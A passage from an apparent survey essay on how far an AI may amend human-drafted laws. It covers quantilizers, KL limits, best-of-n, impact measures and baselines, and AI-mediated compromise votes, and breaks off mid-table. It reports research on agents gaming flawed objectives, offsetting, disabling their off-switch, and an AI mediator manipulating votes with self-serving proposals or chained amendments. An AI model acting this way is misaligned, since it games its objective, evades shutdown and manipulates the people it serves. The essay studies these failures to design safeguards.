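The AI cannot change the first term. The second is zero if *P* equals *P\** and negative otherwise, so *P\** is the best choice. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), a paper on steering AI agents, contains a short proof along these lines. *P\** is also the best choice under a hard KL limit when *β* is set so that *P\** exactly reaches the limit. A distribution that scored higher within the limit would also beat *P\** under the penalty, which the proof rules out.

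Machine learning developers commonly use this objective to fine-tune language models on human feedback, with the original model as *Q*. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a Bayesian update in which *Q* is the prior belief about what to write and the score is the evidence. They also point out that without the penalty, the best distribution puts all its probability on the top-scoring text.

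The result depends heavily on *β*. Suppose people make edit A once in a million times and every other amendment leaves the maximum support at four years. Edit A gains 900 points, so the formula multiplies its odds by e^(900/*β*). The AI then chooses edit A 0.8% of the time if *β* is 100 and 98.5% of the time if *β* is 50. Whoever sets the penalty therefore needs a fairly good idea of how large the errors in the score can be, and a proxy objective is dangerous mainly when people lack that knowledge.

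### The best choice under a maximum-ratio limit

If the maximum ratio is 1/*q*, the AI may give each text *x* a probability of at most *Q(x)*/*q*. To get the highest expected score, it gives the best text the maximum probability, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which happens when the texts used have a combined base probability of *q*. The result is a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction *q* of what people would write, in proportion to how likely people are to write each text.

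*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the exact definition, in which the text at the boundary receives the leftover probability. If *q* is 1, the AI imitates people. As *q* approaches 0, the AI comes closer to always choosing the highest-scoring text that people could produce.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, derive the same rule from a penalty. The AI may exceed a ratio of *M*, but is penalized for the excess. If the penalty per unit of excess probability is at least the highest possible score, exceeding the ratio never improves the AI's result, and the AI does best by picking from the top 1/*M*. The penalty therefore works like a hard limit, provided that scores have a known maximum.

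They also give a simple way to approximate this rule. The AI draws *N* drafts from the base distribution, ranks them, and picks one at random from the best *N*/*M*, rounded up, where *M* is the maximum ratio. With 1,000 drafts and a maximum ratio of 100, it picks one of the ten best. Every event's probability stays within 1/*N* of its probability under the exact rule. *Quantilization*, a reference entry last edited in 2024, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. For an AI that ranks drafts, the selection is easy to build, but getting the right base distribution is difficult.

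A quantilizer has to draw its action at random. Carey warns against methods that add a bonus for human-like actions to the score and then always take the highest-scoring action. When there are very many possible actions, as with long texts, each has almost no base probability, and always choosing one of them can lead to unlimited losses. The random draw makes the limit harder to enforce than an edit count. Someone who sees only the amended policy can't tell whether the AI drew it at random from the top 1% or would have chosen it every time, so an auditor would have to supervise the draw.

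### Taylor's guarantee

Jessica Taylor introduced quantilizers in a 2016 paper while she was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Her main result concerns costs that the objective omits. Let *c(x)* be the hidden cost of text *x*, which is never negative. A quantilizer gives no text more than *Q(x)*/*q*, so

E_*P*[*c*] = Σ *P(x)* *c(x)* ≤ Σ [*Q(x)*/*q*] *c(x)* = E_*Q*[*c*] / *q*

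The expected cost is at most 1/*q* times what it would be if people did the amending. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an AI that picks from the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and one that picks from the top 1% has at most 100 times. The bound holds even if nobody knows what the hidden costs are and the objective favors the costly texts as strongly as possible.

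No looser rule gives the same protection. If the AI raised the probability of even one text by more than a factor of 1/*q*, the bound would fail if all the hidden cost came from that text. Among the rules that give this protection, a quantilizer achieves the highest expected score.

The bound is weak if human amendments do a lot of hidden damage on average. If that average is $1 million, an AI that picks from the top 1% could do $100 million of damage on average. The theorem also assumes that the objective leaves out only harms, not benefits, which is doubtful for policies. Suppose half of all human amendments have a hidden benefit of 10 and the other half a hidden harm of 10. The average hidden harm is zero, so the bound, which is 1/*q* times that average, is also zero. But if the objective ranks the harmful half higher, an AI that picks from the top 50% will choose a harmful amendment every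 time, causing a harm of 10.

Carey extends the theorem to cover this. If the hidden costs of the base distribution outweigh its hidden benefits by at most *k* on average, and no hidden benefit exceeds *b*, the expected true value is at least

E_*P*[*U*] − *k*/*q* − *b*(1 − *q*)/*q*

In the example, *k* is 0, *b* is 10 and *q* is 0.5, which gives the loss of 10. If hidden benefits can be arbitrarily large, only exact imitation has any guarantee. MIRI mentions a related weakness, that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

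MIRI reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Van Erven and Harremoës show that divergences add up across independent choices, so the maximum ratios between the AI's probabilities and the human's multiply. Suppose an AI amends ten sections separately, each time picking from the top 10%. If the harms of the ten amendments add up, the total expected harm is at most ten times what it would be under human drafting. If the harm comes only from all ten in combination, that combination may be up to 10^10 times likelier than under human drafting. Ranking complete amended policies avoids this compounding within a single statute, but it returns when the AI amends one law after another.

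Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks and games with flawed objectives. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward when the designer wanted it to travel. In another, a pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer wanted it to avoid. Ordinary optimizers exploited the flaw in all three tasks and got worse true scores than the quantilizers. Picking from the top 1% clearly beat plain imitation of human players on the hopping robot task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including pinball, the only task to which the guarantee applied. Carey notes that the trained agents only approximated true quantilizers, so they could fall short of the guarantee.

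### The best of a million drafts

Another way to use a base distribution is to draw *n* drafts and always take the one with the highest score. Developers call this best-of-*n* and often use it with language models. Let *F(x)* be the probability that a random draft scores no higher than *x*, and *F⁻(x)* the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two texts have the same score, *x* wins when all *n* drafts score no higher than *x* but not all score lower, which has the probability

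*F(x)*^*n* − *F⁻(x)*^*n*

This is at most *n*(*F(x)* − *F⁻(x)*), which equals *n* *Q(x)*. So best-of-*n* makes no text more than *n* times as likely as it is under *Q*, and Taylor's bound applies with *n* in place of 1/*q*. For a million drafts, the maximum-ratio divergence is at most ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8 nats.

The KL divergence is lower. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove that it is at most ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, a formula many papers have given as the exact value. For a million drafts, this bound is about 12.8 nats. The true divergence can be much smaller. In one of their examples, there are only two possible outputs, each with a probability of one half, and the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats however many drafts one takes.

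A KL divergence limit of 13 nats is loose enough to let a government ask a million people to amend the housing Act and always adopt the highest-scoring version. If one person in a million would make edit A, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the drafts contains it. The government would then adopt edit A, because it scores far above everything else. With 1,000 drafts, the chance is only 0.1% and the KL divergence is at most 5.9 nats.

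### A one-in-a-million disaster

Suppose a disastrous amendment has a base probability of one in a million, and the AI's objective scores it higher than anything else. How likely can the AI make it? Under a maximum-ratio limit of *r* nats, the answer is e^*r* in a million. Under a KL limit, the AI can raise the probability *p* until

*p* ln [*p*/10^−6] + (1 − *p*) ln [(1 − *p*)/(1 − 10^−6)] = *r*

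The rest of its probability goes to all other amendments in human proportions, since any other division would cost more nats.

| Limit | Highest probability under a KL limit | Highest probability under a maximum-ratio limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 0.0003% |
| 5 nats | 41% | 0.015% |
| 10 nats | 76% | 2.2% |
| 13.8 nats | 100% | 100% |

The KL figures are so much higher because KL divergence is an average. Making the disaster certain gives a divergence of 13.8 nats, and making it happen about three quarters of the time gives roughly three quarters of that. A maximum-ratio limit applies to each text separately, so the AI can't offset a disaster on some occasions by behaving ordinarily on most.

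Tightening the KL limit reduces the risk, but it leaves the AI very little room to favor some amendments over others. To keep the probability of the disaster at or below one in 10,000, a maximum-ratio limit can be as loose as 4.6 nats, which still lets the AI pick from the top 1% of human amendments. A KL limit would have to be 0.00036 nats. Under that limit, the AI could raise the probability of an amendment that half of all people would make from 50% to only 51.3%. KL limits have other weaknesses against a strong optimizer, but this one follows from the definition of KL divergence alone.

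### Where the base distribution would come from

Legislatures keep records of real amendments, but each proposal attracts only a few, and the people who submit them may be trying to influence the count. If every amendment to Italy's constitutional reform had counted equally, Roberto Calderoli's 82 million would have made up most of the distribution.

A government could instead ask 200 randomly chosen drafters to amend a proposal, then have the AI pick at random from the ten highest-scoring drafts. The AI chooses any given draft with a probability of at most one in ten, so its expected hidden harm is at most a tenth of the total for all 200 drafts, or 20 times the human average. This bound doesn't require a model of how people write. However, the AI can only choose among drafts that people have written, and with 200 drafts it can make any one of them at most 200 times as likely as random selection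 would.

A language model trained to imitate drafters could easily supply a million drafts, but the guarantee would then apply to the model's distribution rather than the human one. If the model is ten times as likely as people to write a harmful text, a quantilizer based on the model may produce that text with ten times the probability the limit was meant to allow. Such errors matter most for texts that people rarely write, where they are also hard to detect. Showing with 95% confidence that people write a text less than once in a million times would take about three million human drafts without a single instance. Abdulhai, White and colleagues had models revise student essays, and their results also suggest that an ordinary language model is a poor substitute for human editors.

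A model that predicts a known drafter's text almost word for word is also a problem, because it puts nearly all the base probability on one text and the AI can then change very little. The distribution should therefore describe a population of drafters, and somebody has to choose that population. Wrecking amendments are quite probable among all legislators, because opponents of a bill often write them. Edit B would be much rarer in a base distribution drawn from people who share the proposers' aims.

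Edit C would remain a problem even then. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid handing its decisions to an unrestricted optimizer, as long as that step is very unlikely under the base distribution. But delegating decisions to an office is normal in legislation, and section 4 of the housing Act already does so. Sympathetic drafters might write "terms" instead of "form" without noticing what the change allowed, so a quantilizer could choose the edit often.

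### When people rarely write good answers

A common objection to these limits uses a Sudoku puzzle. Suppose a person can solve the puzzle, but the AI can't reproduce the person's reasoning and only learns to fill in the grid in a human-looking way. If there are 50 empty cells and it gets each one right half the time, it solves the whole puzzle about once in 10^15 attempts. A quantilizer with a maximum ratio of a million would then solve it about once in a billion attempts, even if its objective rewards only correct solutions. To let the AI solve the puzzle every time, the limit would have to rise to 34.7 nats, which would also let it choose a one-in-a-million disaster every time. A tax reform with 50 rates that must balance to the dollar would raise the same difficulty.

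Recent work on language models describes this problem as one of coverage, meaning how much probability the base distribution gives to good answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-*n* can perform optimally with the right number of drafts if coverage is good enough, but that with too many drafts it exploits errors in the score. Sriraman and Block put the two effects into one formula. They compare the top-1/*M* rule with an expert by how often each one's output beats a random draft from the base distribution. Up to a constant factor, the rule falls short of the expert by at most

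*E_M* + *Mε* + 1/*N*

*E_M* is the part of the expert's behavior that lies beyond a maximum ratio of *M*, *ε* is roughly how often the proxy objective ranks two random drafts wrongly, and *N* is the number of drafts. Raising *M* brings more of the expert's answers within reach but multiplies the proxy's errors. If the proxy misranks one pair in 1,000, the guarantee is worthless once *M* reaches 1,000. For the Sudoku, *M* would have to be around 10^15. Sriraman and Block also show that even with a perfect objective, matching an expert can take about *M* drafts.

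One reply, based on the formula, is that Sudoku at least doesn't need a tight limit, because anyone can check a finished grid and *ε* is therefore zero. Balancing tax rates is similar. People can write that the levy "shall be set at the rate that covers the payments", which is a fairly probable sentence, and leave the arithmetic to a program. The limit then applies to the rule, so the program can find a rate that nobody would have guessed.

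When the difficult part of an amendment is a matter of judgement, the AI could explain its idea step by step until people would plausibly write the amendment themselves, which raises its base probability. This restores some of the human vetting, but it also lets the AI influence the distribution that is supposed to restrain it. A sufficiently persuasive system could make almost any amendment probable. Measuring the base distribution before the AI has spoken to anyone would prevent this, but would exclude most amendments that people would rarely think of, including good ones. MIRI accepts a similar loss, expecting that agents that settle for good strategies will reduce both the benefits and the risks of smarter-than-human AI.

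## Limiting predicted consequences

People mostly care about what a policy does, so limits on wording and on improbability are both indirect. A limit on predicted consequences lets the AI change any amount of text, as long as the forecast effects of the amended policy stay close to those of the proposal. This limit allows a plain-language version of a statute, since it changes no payments, but rules out edit A even though that edit changes only one character. The AI could also make good amendments that people would rarely think of.

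The radius is also easier to choose. Ministers know what a 5% rise in spending means, but few could say what an AI might do under a divergence limit of 4.6 nats.

### A list of measures

The simplest rule uses *k* measures, such as annual spending and the number of households paid. Let *m_i(x)* be the predicted value of measure *i* if the text *x* becomes law, *a* the proposal and *r_i* the radius for that measure. The AI may adopt *x* only if

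|*m_i(x)* − *m_i(a)*| ≤ *r_i* for every *i* from 1 to *k*

Suppose that 10,000 households earning under $40,000 rent their homes and another 6,000 own them, and that everyone eligible applies. The housing Act then pays 10,000 households a total of $24 million a year. Let the radius be 5% for both measures, in every year that the forecast covers. Whether an edit passes can depend on how far ahead the forecast looks and what it assumes about the housing office:

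| | Forecast to 2029, office acts as before | Forecast to 2036, office acts as before | Forecast to 2036, office may use any power it has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A | Passes | Fails: $24 million in 2031 instead of nothing | Fails |
| Edit B | Fails: 16,000 households | Fails | Fails |
| Edit C | Passes | Passes | Fails: the office could turn every household away |

The rule handles edit B well, which the other limits tend to let through. It catches edit A only if the forecast runs past 2030, and edit C only if the forecast covers what the office could do with its new power.

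The rule can also block a correction. If the forecaster reads the misprinted Arkansas marriage law literally, removing the stray "not" greatly reduces the predicted number of child marriages, so the rule blocks the correction. If the forecaster assumes that clerks and courts would have ignored the misprint, the correction doesn't change the forecast and the rule allows it.

Another weakness is that the limit covers only the consequences on the list. Neither measure covers hotels, so the AI could raise the levy from 1% to 10% without exceeding either radius. Whoever writes the list would have to anticipate hotels and everything else an amendment might affect.

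### Impact measures

AI safety researchers have tried to do without such a list by using impact measures. An impact measure penalizes an AI for how far it changes the world, or what can be achieved in it, relative to a baseline, which is usually a world where the AI does nothing. None of the designs below was meant for legislation, but one can adapt them by using a baseline in which the proposal becomes law unamended. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a similar reference point that Kosoy suggested in 2021, the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human.

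Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the AI the objective

*u* − *μR*

where *u* is its score on the task, *R* is its impact and *μ* is the weight of the penalty. They would measure impact with millions or even billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Most of these facts are unimportant, but an AI could hardly gain great power without disturbing some of them. For every combination *V* of values, the AI estimates the probability of *V* if it is switched on and if it is not, and *R* is the largest difference. Adapted to amendments, this becomes

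*R(x)* = max_*V* |*P(V | x)* − *P(V | a)*|

With so many facts, any exact combination is very improbable, so the largest difference in probability can be tiny even if everything has changed. Suppose the proposal leads to one of 1,000 equally likely combinations, and the amended policy leads to one of 1,000 equally likely others. *R* is then only 0.001, but half the sum of the absolute differences, the distance Anthis and colleagues applied to budgets, is at its maximum of 1. Armstrong and Levinstein do allow for "softer" versions of their formula.

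Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure lost options instead. Let *reach(s, y)* be a number from 0 to 1 that is higher the sooner an agent in state *s* could bring about state *y*. If *s* is the actual state, *s′* the baseline state and *S* the set of all states, relative reachability is

(1/|*S*|) Σ_*y* max(*reach(s′, y)* − *reach(s, y)*, 0)

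The penalty is the average loss of reachability. Breaking a hundred vases gets a larger penalty than breaking one because it puts more states out of reach. Likewise, an amendment that demolished public housing would get a larger penalty than a levy that the next legislature could repeal. Later legislatures could also repeal the housing Act after edit A, so edit A gets no penalty if the measure counts only whether an outcome is still possible. It gets one only if the measure also discounts outcomes that take longer to reach.

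Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalize this idea into attainable utility preservation. The agent has a task and also a set of auxiliary goals, which may be random. *Q_i(s, b)* is the most it could achieve on goal *i* after taking action *b* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. Its score for each action is

*U(s, b)* − *λ* Σ_*i* |*Q_i(s, b)* − *Q_i(s, ∅)*| / Σ_*i* *Q_i(s, ∅)*

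The designers may have misstated the goal, and nobody knows the correct one. But an action that changes how well many different goals can be achieved, such as breaking expensive factory equipment, probably affects the correct goal too.

For amendments, let *Q_i(x)* be the most that later governments could achieve on goal *i* if *x* is law. The score becomes

*U(x)* − *λ* Σ_*i* |*Q_i(x)* − *Q_i(a)*| / Σ_*i* *Q_i(a)*

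Suppose there are three goals, and under the proposal a government in 2035 could reach 100 points on building roads, 80 on cutting taxes and 60 on housing the poor. After edit A, with the payments still running, it could reach 94, 74 and 66. The three 6-point changes add up to 18 points, or 7.5% of the original 240. A hard limit of 5% would block edit A, but a penalty would need a *λ* above 12,000 to outweigh the 900 points that edit A adds to the task score. Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this problem by capping the task score at a level that is fairly easy to reach. If the score stopped rising at four years of support, edit A would gain nothing.

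### What the experiments found

Armstrong and Levinstein's paper is theoretical, but Krakovna and colleagues tested their measure on small grids in which a software agent could cause a side effect while doing a task. In one, the agent could reach its goal by pushing a box into a corner, where it would be stuck, or by taking a slightly longer path that left the box movable. Agents with a penalty based on relative reachability or attainable utility took the longer path. A cruder penalty, based on the difficulty of returning to the baseline state, failed because pushing the box in either direction incurred the maximum penalty, so the agent had no reason to take the longer path.

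Turner and colleagues used five such grids, and attainable utility preservation gave the best outcome in all of them, while relative reachability failed in two. In one test, five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects. However, a simpler version that looked only one step ahead disabled its own off-switch. In their worked example of this failure, looking one step ahead gives a penalty of 1, but the penalty should be 250 at the discount rate used in the experiments. A forecast that stops before 2030 underrates edit A for the same reason.

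The method also worked, though unevenly, in a larger and less predictable setting. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested it in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die. On a task with random changes, the agent using the method earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward with 39% of its side effects. On two static tasks, it caused about three quarters of the ordinary agent's side effects in one and 63% in the other, where it also earned less reward. An agent simply penalized for changing cells caused fewer side effects on the static tasks, but it usually earned nothing on the task with random changes, which resembles public policy more than the static tasks do.

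In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents asked one another for favors, some of which could harm an absent team. A penalty on such harm reduced it from 43.9% to 24.1% of the risky favors, but the share of all favors that the agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%.

These experiments show that a penalty can restrain an agent that causes damage through indifference. They are weaker evidence that it can restrain a capable optimizer, which searches for amendments that score high and have little measured impact. If the forecast stops before 2030, edit A has no measured impact, so the AI will make it however heavy the penalty is.

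Designers usually start with a high penalty and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the first behavior that appears after "do nothing" may already be dangerous. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, add that agents that predict consequences in detail are especially likely to do nothing, because almost every action in a chaotic world changes a great deal.

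Some work from 2026 goes back to lists. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines side effects by a contract that names the things an agent might affect, including legal commitments and security permissions. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of Turner's penalty but replace the auxiliary goals with scores from any set of overseers:

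*Δ(x)* = Σ_*i* |*q_i(x)* − *q_i(a)*|

Here *q_i* is the score from overseer *i*, and the unamended proposal *a* again replaces the cautious default action. For the housing Act, the overseers could be models run by the finance ministry, a tenants' group and the hotel association. They don't have to agree on what a good policy is, and none has to understand the whole Act. The hotel association, for example, would at least notice a 10% levy.

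### Choosing the baseline

If the baseline is today's world, the housing Act itself counts as a large impact, because it raises the number of households paid from zero to 10,000. This baseline can also make an AI interfere with changes it did not cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry person. Agents that compared the world with its starting state took the sushi off the belt, because the person would otherwise have eaten it.

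A baseline in which the AI never acts avoids this, but Krakovna and colleagues found that it leads to "offsetting". An agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. After collecting the reward, the agent put the vase back, because the vase was broken in the baseline. An AI that adopted the housing Act under such a baseline could reduce its measured impact by raising public-housing rents by $200 a month.

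Using the unamended proposal as the baseline removes that incentive, because the payments are then part of the baseline and cancelling them counts as a change. But the baseline also includes the proposal's faults. Suppose the levy raises only half the money needed, so the payments run out every June. An amendment that keeps them going until December doubles annual spending, which exceeds the 5% limit. Krakovna and colleagues describe a related problem with a car on a winding road. If the car crashes whenever the agent does nothing, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in it.

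Even if each amendment is limited, the effects of a series of amendments can accumulate. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced a "stepwise" baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. It removes the reason to put the vase back, because the agent is penalized only once for taking it off. In legislation, this baseline would compare each amended policy with its own proposal, given the laws already in force. If ten budgets in a row each exceed their proposals by 5%, and each proposal starts from the previous year's spending, the tenth budget ends up 63% higher than it would have been without the amendments. Comparing the present with a world in which the AI never amended anything would prevent this drift, but after ten years nobody can say what people would have proposed in that world.

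### Changes that cancel each other

An AI can also make offsetting edits within a single statute. Suppose 10,000 of the 16,000 low-income households earn under $30,000, 6,000 of them renters and 4,000 homeowners. If the AI makes edit B and also lowers the income limit to $30,000, the Act still pays 10,000 households $24 million a year. Neither measure changes, but 4,000 renters have lost their payments to 4,000 homeowners.

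Comparing the two policies household by household before adding anything up solves this problem. The change is then 8,000 households rather than zero. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula of this kind, which subtracts from the expected outcome a penalty proportional to the rate of harm relative to a reference action. If the proposal is the reference, 40% of the households it would have paid are worse off under the changed policy. Household-level comparison requires much more detailed predictions than a forecast of totals.

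Some offsetting is desirable. Vika (2020), in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, describes an agent that must open the front door to go shopping. The agent should close the door behind it, but a stepwise baseline already treats the open door as normal, so the agent has no reason to close it. Likewise, if the payments encouraged landlords to raise rents, people would want a later amendment to counteract that. Vika suggests allowing all offsetting and rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays done, which would keep the rescued vase off the belt.

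Lindner and colleagues reply that such rewards give the agent a reason to avoid being shut down, and that offsetting "is still an unsolved problem". For example, an AI editing the housing Act has a reason to make edit A if it earns points for every year in which households receive support.

### Powers that nobody has used yet

Edit C may have no effect for years. The office could keep its old form until a new director decides that only people with a bank account may apply. A forecast of what the office will probably do would miss this possibility.

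*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) proposes penalizing influence for this reason, so that an agent avoids positions where it could easily cause side effects. Attainable utility preservation partly does this by penalizing gains in the agent's ability as well as losses. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli had the agent's off-switch in mind, since avoiding shutdown increases what an agent can achieve and a penalty on losses alone does not discourage it. In their tests, the version that counted only losses disabled the switch. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) penalizes only harmful changes, which leaves the agent freer to make useful ones but gives up this protection.

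One could measure the effect of edit C by how many households the housing office could turn away if it wanted to. Under the proposal, it could turn away perhaps a few hundred by making the form long and confusing. After edit C, it could turn away all 10,000. The measured change is large even if everyone expects the office to behave well.

This works only if the measure covers the office. Turner's formula measures what the agent itself can achieve, and edit C doesn't increase that unless the AI can influence the office. In the discussion under Vika's post, Turner says that his main concern is to stop AI systems from gaining power, and that some side effects, such as a vase broken on the other side of the planet, are too distant for his measure to detect. A tenant's loss of $200 a month may be just as distant from the AI's own abilities. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*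 claims more broadly that under a stepwise baseline, an AI can undermine every impact measure by creating a second agent.

Measuring the powers of every office, company and AI system that a law affects would catch more transfers of power, but it would also block ordinary legislation, because many useful amendments give somebody discretion, for instance to extend a deadline for a family in hospital.

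### Averages and worst cases

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the office uses edit C to turn away half of all applicants, and otherwise nothing changes. The expected number of households paid falls by 5%, the most the limit allows. A worst-case limit requires every measure to stay within its radius in every future considered. It would block the edit because 5,000 households could lose their payments.

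A worst-case limit applied to every possible future would forbid almost everything. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who then decides a very close election because he had apricots instead of biscuits. They argue that the AI's choice of breakfast shouldn't count as high impact, since the AI could not have predicted the result and any small event might have swung the vote. A compromise is to cap the probability of a large change. If a measure may have at most a 1% chance of moving by more than 5%, edit C fails, while an amendment with a one-in-a-million chance of swinging an election passes. The cap doesn't limit how bad the outcomes in that 1% may be.

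An average can also run over many decisions. Overman and Bayati adjust the penalty after each one:

*λ*_(*t*+1) = *λ_t* + *η*(*ℓ_t* − *α*)

The loss *ℓ_t* lies between 0 and 1 and records how badly the latest decision turned out, *α* is the average loss that people accept, and *η* is the size of the adjustment. The penalty rises after a bad result and falls slowly after good ones. Adding up these adjustments over *T* decisions gives

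average loss = *α* + (*λ_T* − *λ*_0)/(*ηT*)

The penalty cannot rise forever, because above some level the AI adopts every proposal unchanged. If the unchanged proposals are safe, the last term shrinks towards zero or below, and the average loss ends up at or under *α*. This holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, and it requires no probabilities.

With *α* at 1%, the guarantee still permits about ten disasters in 1,000 amendments. Because the loss cannot exceed 1, an amendment that bankrupts the state counts the same as any other amendment with the maximum loss. The method also requires harm to be observable soon after the decision. Edit A causes no harm until 2031, so if nothing else goes wrong before then, the penalty keeps falling.

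## Leaving the judgement of substance to people

A drafter who found the year 2930 in the housing Act would object at once, without needing a forecast or a formula. Some would conclude that people should judge every case this way, because no measurement can determine when a policy has become a different one. American courts take much the same position when an agency changes a regulation after publishing a draft. An appeals court wrote in 1979 that whether the public had fair notice of the change "always requires careful consideration on a case-by-case basis". The US Department of Transportation's *Logical Outgrowth Memorandum* (2024) summarizes the case.

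Two of the memorandum's other cases show why it would be hard to judge substance by measurement. In 1980, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit accepted a rule that limited lead in workplace air to 50 micrograms per cubic meter, although the draft had said 100. In 2013, the same court rejected an emissions rule because the agency had changed work that "will be required" to work that "is required". Both changes are tiny in edit distance, and the court accepted the one that looks like the larger change in policy.

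People could make this judgement at different stages. They could write every option themselves and let the AI only choose among them, they could approve or reject each amendment, or they could appoint an independent body to apply a legal standard.

### Selection without amendment

If the AI is barred from amending proposals, nobody has to decide how much change is too much. But the ban also leaves misprints uncorrected and makes it hard to learn from criticism. In another case from 1980, the D.C. Circuit said that if agencies could adopt only the exact rules they had first published, they would have to ignore all comments or go through an "interminable" series of new drafts. An AI that could only select proposals would face the same choice if a hotel owner showed that the housing Act's levy also taxed emergency shelters.

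People can regain some flexibility by writing alternatives. The court in the lead case remarked that the agency would have served everyone better by listing two or more limits and inviting comments on each. If the drafters of the housing Act wrote three versions of each of its five sections, the AI could choose among 243 Acts made entirely of human text. That gives the AI about 8 bits of choice, compared with 22 bits when it may replace one word in any of ten proposals. The drafters would still have to check that the versions work together, since a section that admits homeowners may not fit a levy meant to pay only for renters. They could read all 243 combinations, but an Act with three versions of each of 20 sections would have about 3.5 billion.

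The AI could also send a proposal back with its reasons and let people redraft it. People would then choose the wording, but the idea behind the change might still come from the AI.

A ban on amendment also leaves the judgement of substance to people only if people wrote the proposals. A legislator could have a language model write one and submit it under a human name, and the selecting AI could then adopt it unchanged.

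### Approval by the authors

Returning each amendment to the people who wrote the proposal applies the disavowal test. The Arkansas legislators could have approved removing the stray "not" in minutes. The drafters of the housing Act would reject edits A and B, and would reject edit C if they saw what "terms" allowed the office to do.

But once the authors accept an amendment, it becomes their own proposal, so a limit on distance no longer restricts it. The AI could replace the entire Act if they agreed to sign the result. This is acceptable if the limit is meant to ensure that somebody consents to each policy, but it is a serious gap if the limit is also meant to stop one system's ideas from dominating public policy.

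People other than the drafters may also have a claim on the text. A tenants' group might have campaigned for the housing Act because it excluded homeowners, and its members would have reason to complain if the drafters dropped that exclusion in private. A vote would include them, or at least their representatives.

### AI-written compromises and the vote

*AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) presents the most developed model of such a vote. It concerns communities that want to write a shared text, such as a constitution. Each participant has an ideal text, represented as a point in a space where distance stands for disagreement. The status quo, *r*, is the text that stays in force if nothing passes. Each participant starts in a coalition of one.

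An AI mediator then picks two coalitions and proposes a compromise text *p*. In the simplest version, a participant with the ideal text *v* accepts it if

*d(v, p)* < *d(v, r)*

so that anything closer to the ideal than the status quo is good enough. Those who accept form a new coalition around *p*. Under "coalition discipline", members may leave their old coalition only if enough of them approve the compromise. The process repeats until one coalition contains a majority.

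Larger coalitions should have more influence on the compromise. For two coalitions with *m* and *n* members, gathered around the texts *a* and *b*, Briman and colleagues define it as the text *x* that minimizes

[*m* *d(a, x)* + *n* *d(b, x)*] / (*m* + *n*)

They write that in ordinary space this gives the weighted average of the two positions, but it does so only if the distances are squared. Suppose 60 people want payments of $200 a month and 40 want $300. The weighted average is $240, but the formula as written gives $200, so the larger group gets everything it wants. The experiments on text avoid this problem because they use the average directly.

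In those experiments, GPT-3.5 wrote sentences of at most 15 words about how to deal with global warming, and each of the 10 to 1,000 simulated participants received one as an ideal. To form a compromise, the model wrote ten sentences combining two coalitions' texts, and a program chose the one whose embedding was closest to the weighted average. With the best set of instructions, a majority formed after 4.8 rounds on average, compared with 7.5 when the model wrote only one candidate sentence and 41.8 when it wrote a random one. Coalition discipline brought the final text closer to its supporters' ideals, but when participants also insisted on an improvement over the status quo, some runs found no majority within 10,000 rounds.

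The participants who voted on these sentences were simulated. Each approved any sentence whose embedding was close to that of their ideal text, but a rule and its opposite often have similar embeddings. The mediator also had access to everyone's ideal text, and no participant misstated theirs to gain an advantage. The results show that a language model can quickly find text in the middle of an embedding space, but not that people would recognize that text as a compromise.

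The model also assumes a mediator with no aims of its own. Suppose there are no housing payments today, and three legislators would ideally pay $180, $200 and $220 a month. A mediator seeking a compromise would propose about $200. But under the acceptance rule above, an AI that wanted the largest possible payment could propose $399. The second and third legislators would accept, because $399 is closer to their ideals than nothing. A human proposal of $200 would beat $399 or any other amount in a direct vote, so the legislators need the unamended proposal on the ballot.

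Repeated votes create another opening. Suppose a proposal divides $24 million equally among three districts, and the AI puts a series of amendments to a majority vote, each against the version that won the last one:

| | District 1 | District 2 | District 3 | Districts in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | $8m | $8m | $8m | |
| First amendment | $12m | $12m | $0 | 1 and 2 |
| Second amendment | $13m | $0 | $11m | 1 and 3 |
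| Third amendment | $0 | $1m | $23m | 2 and 3 |

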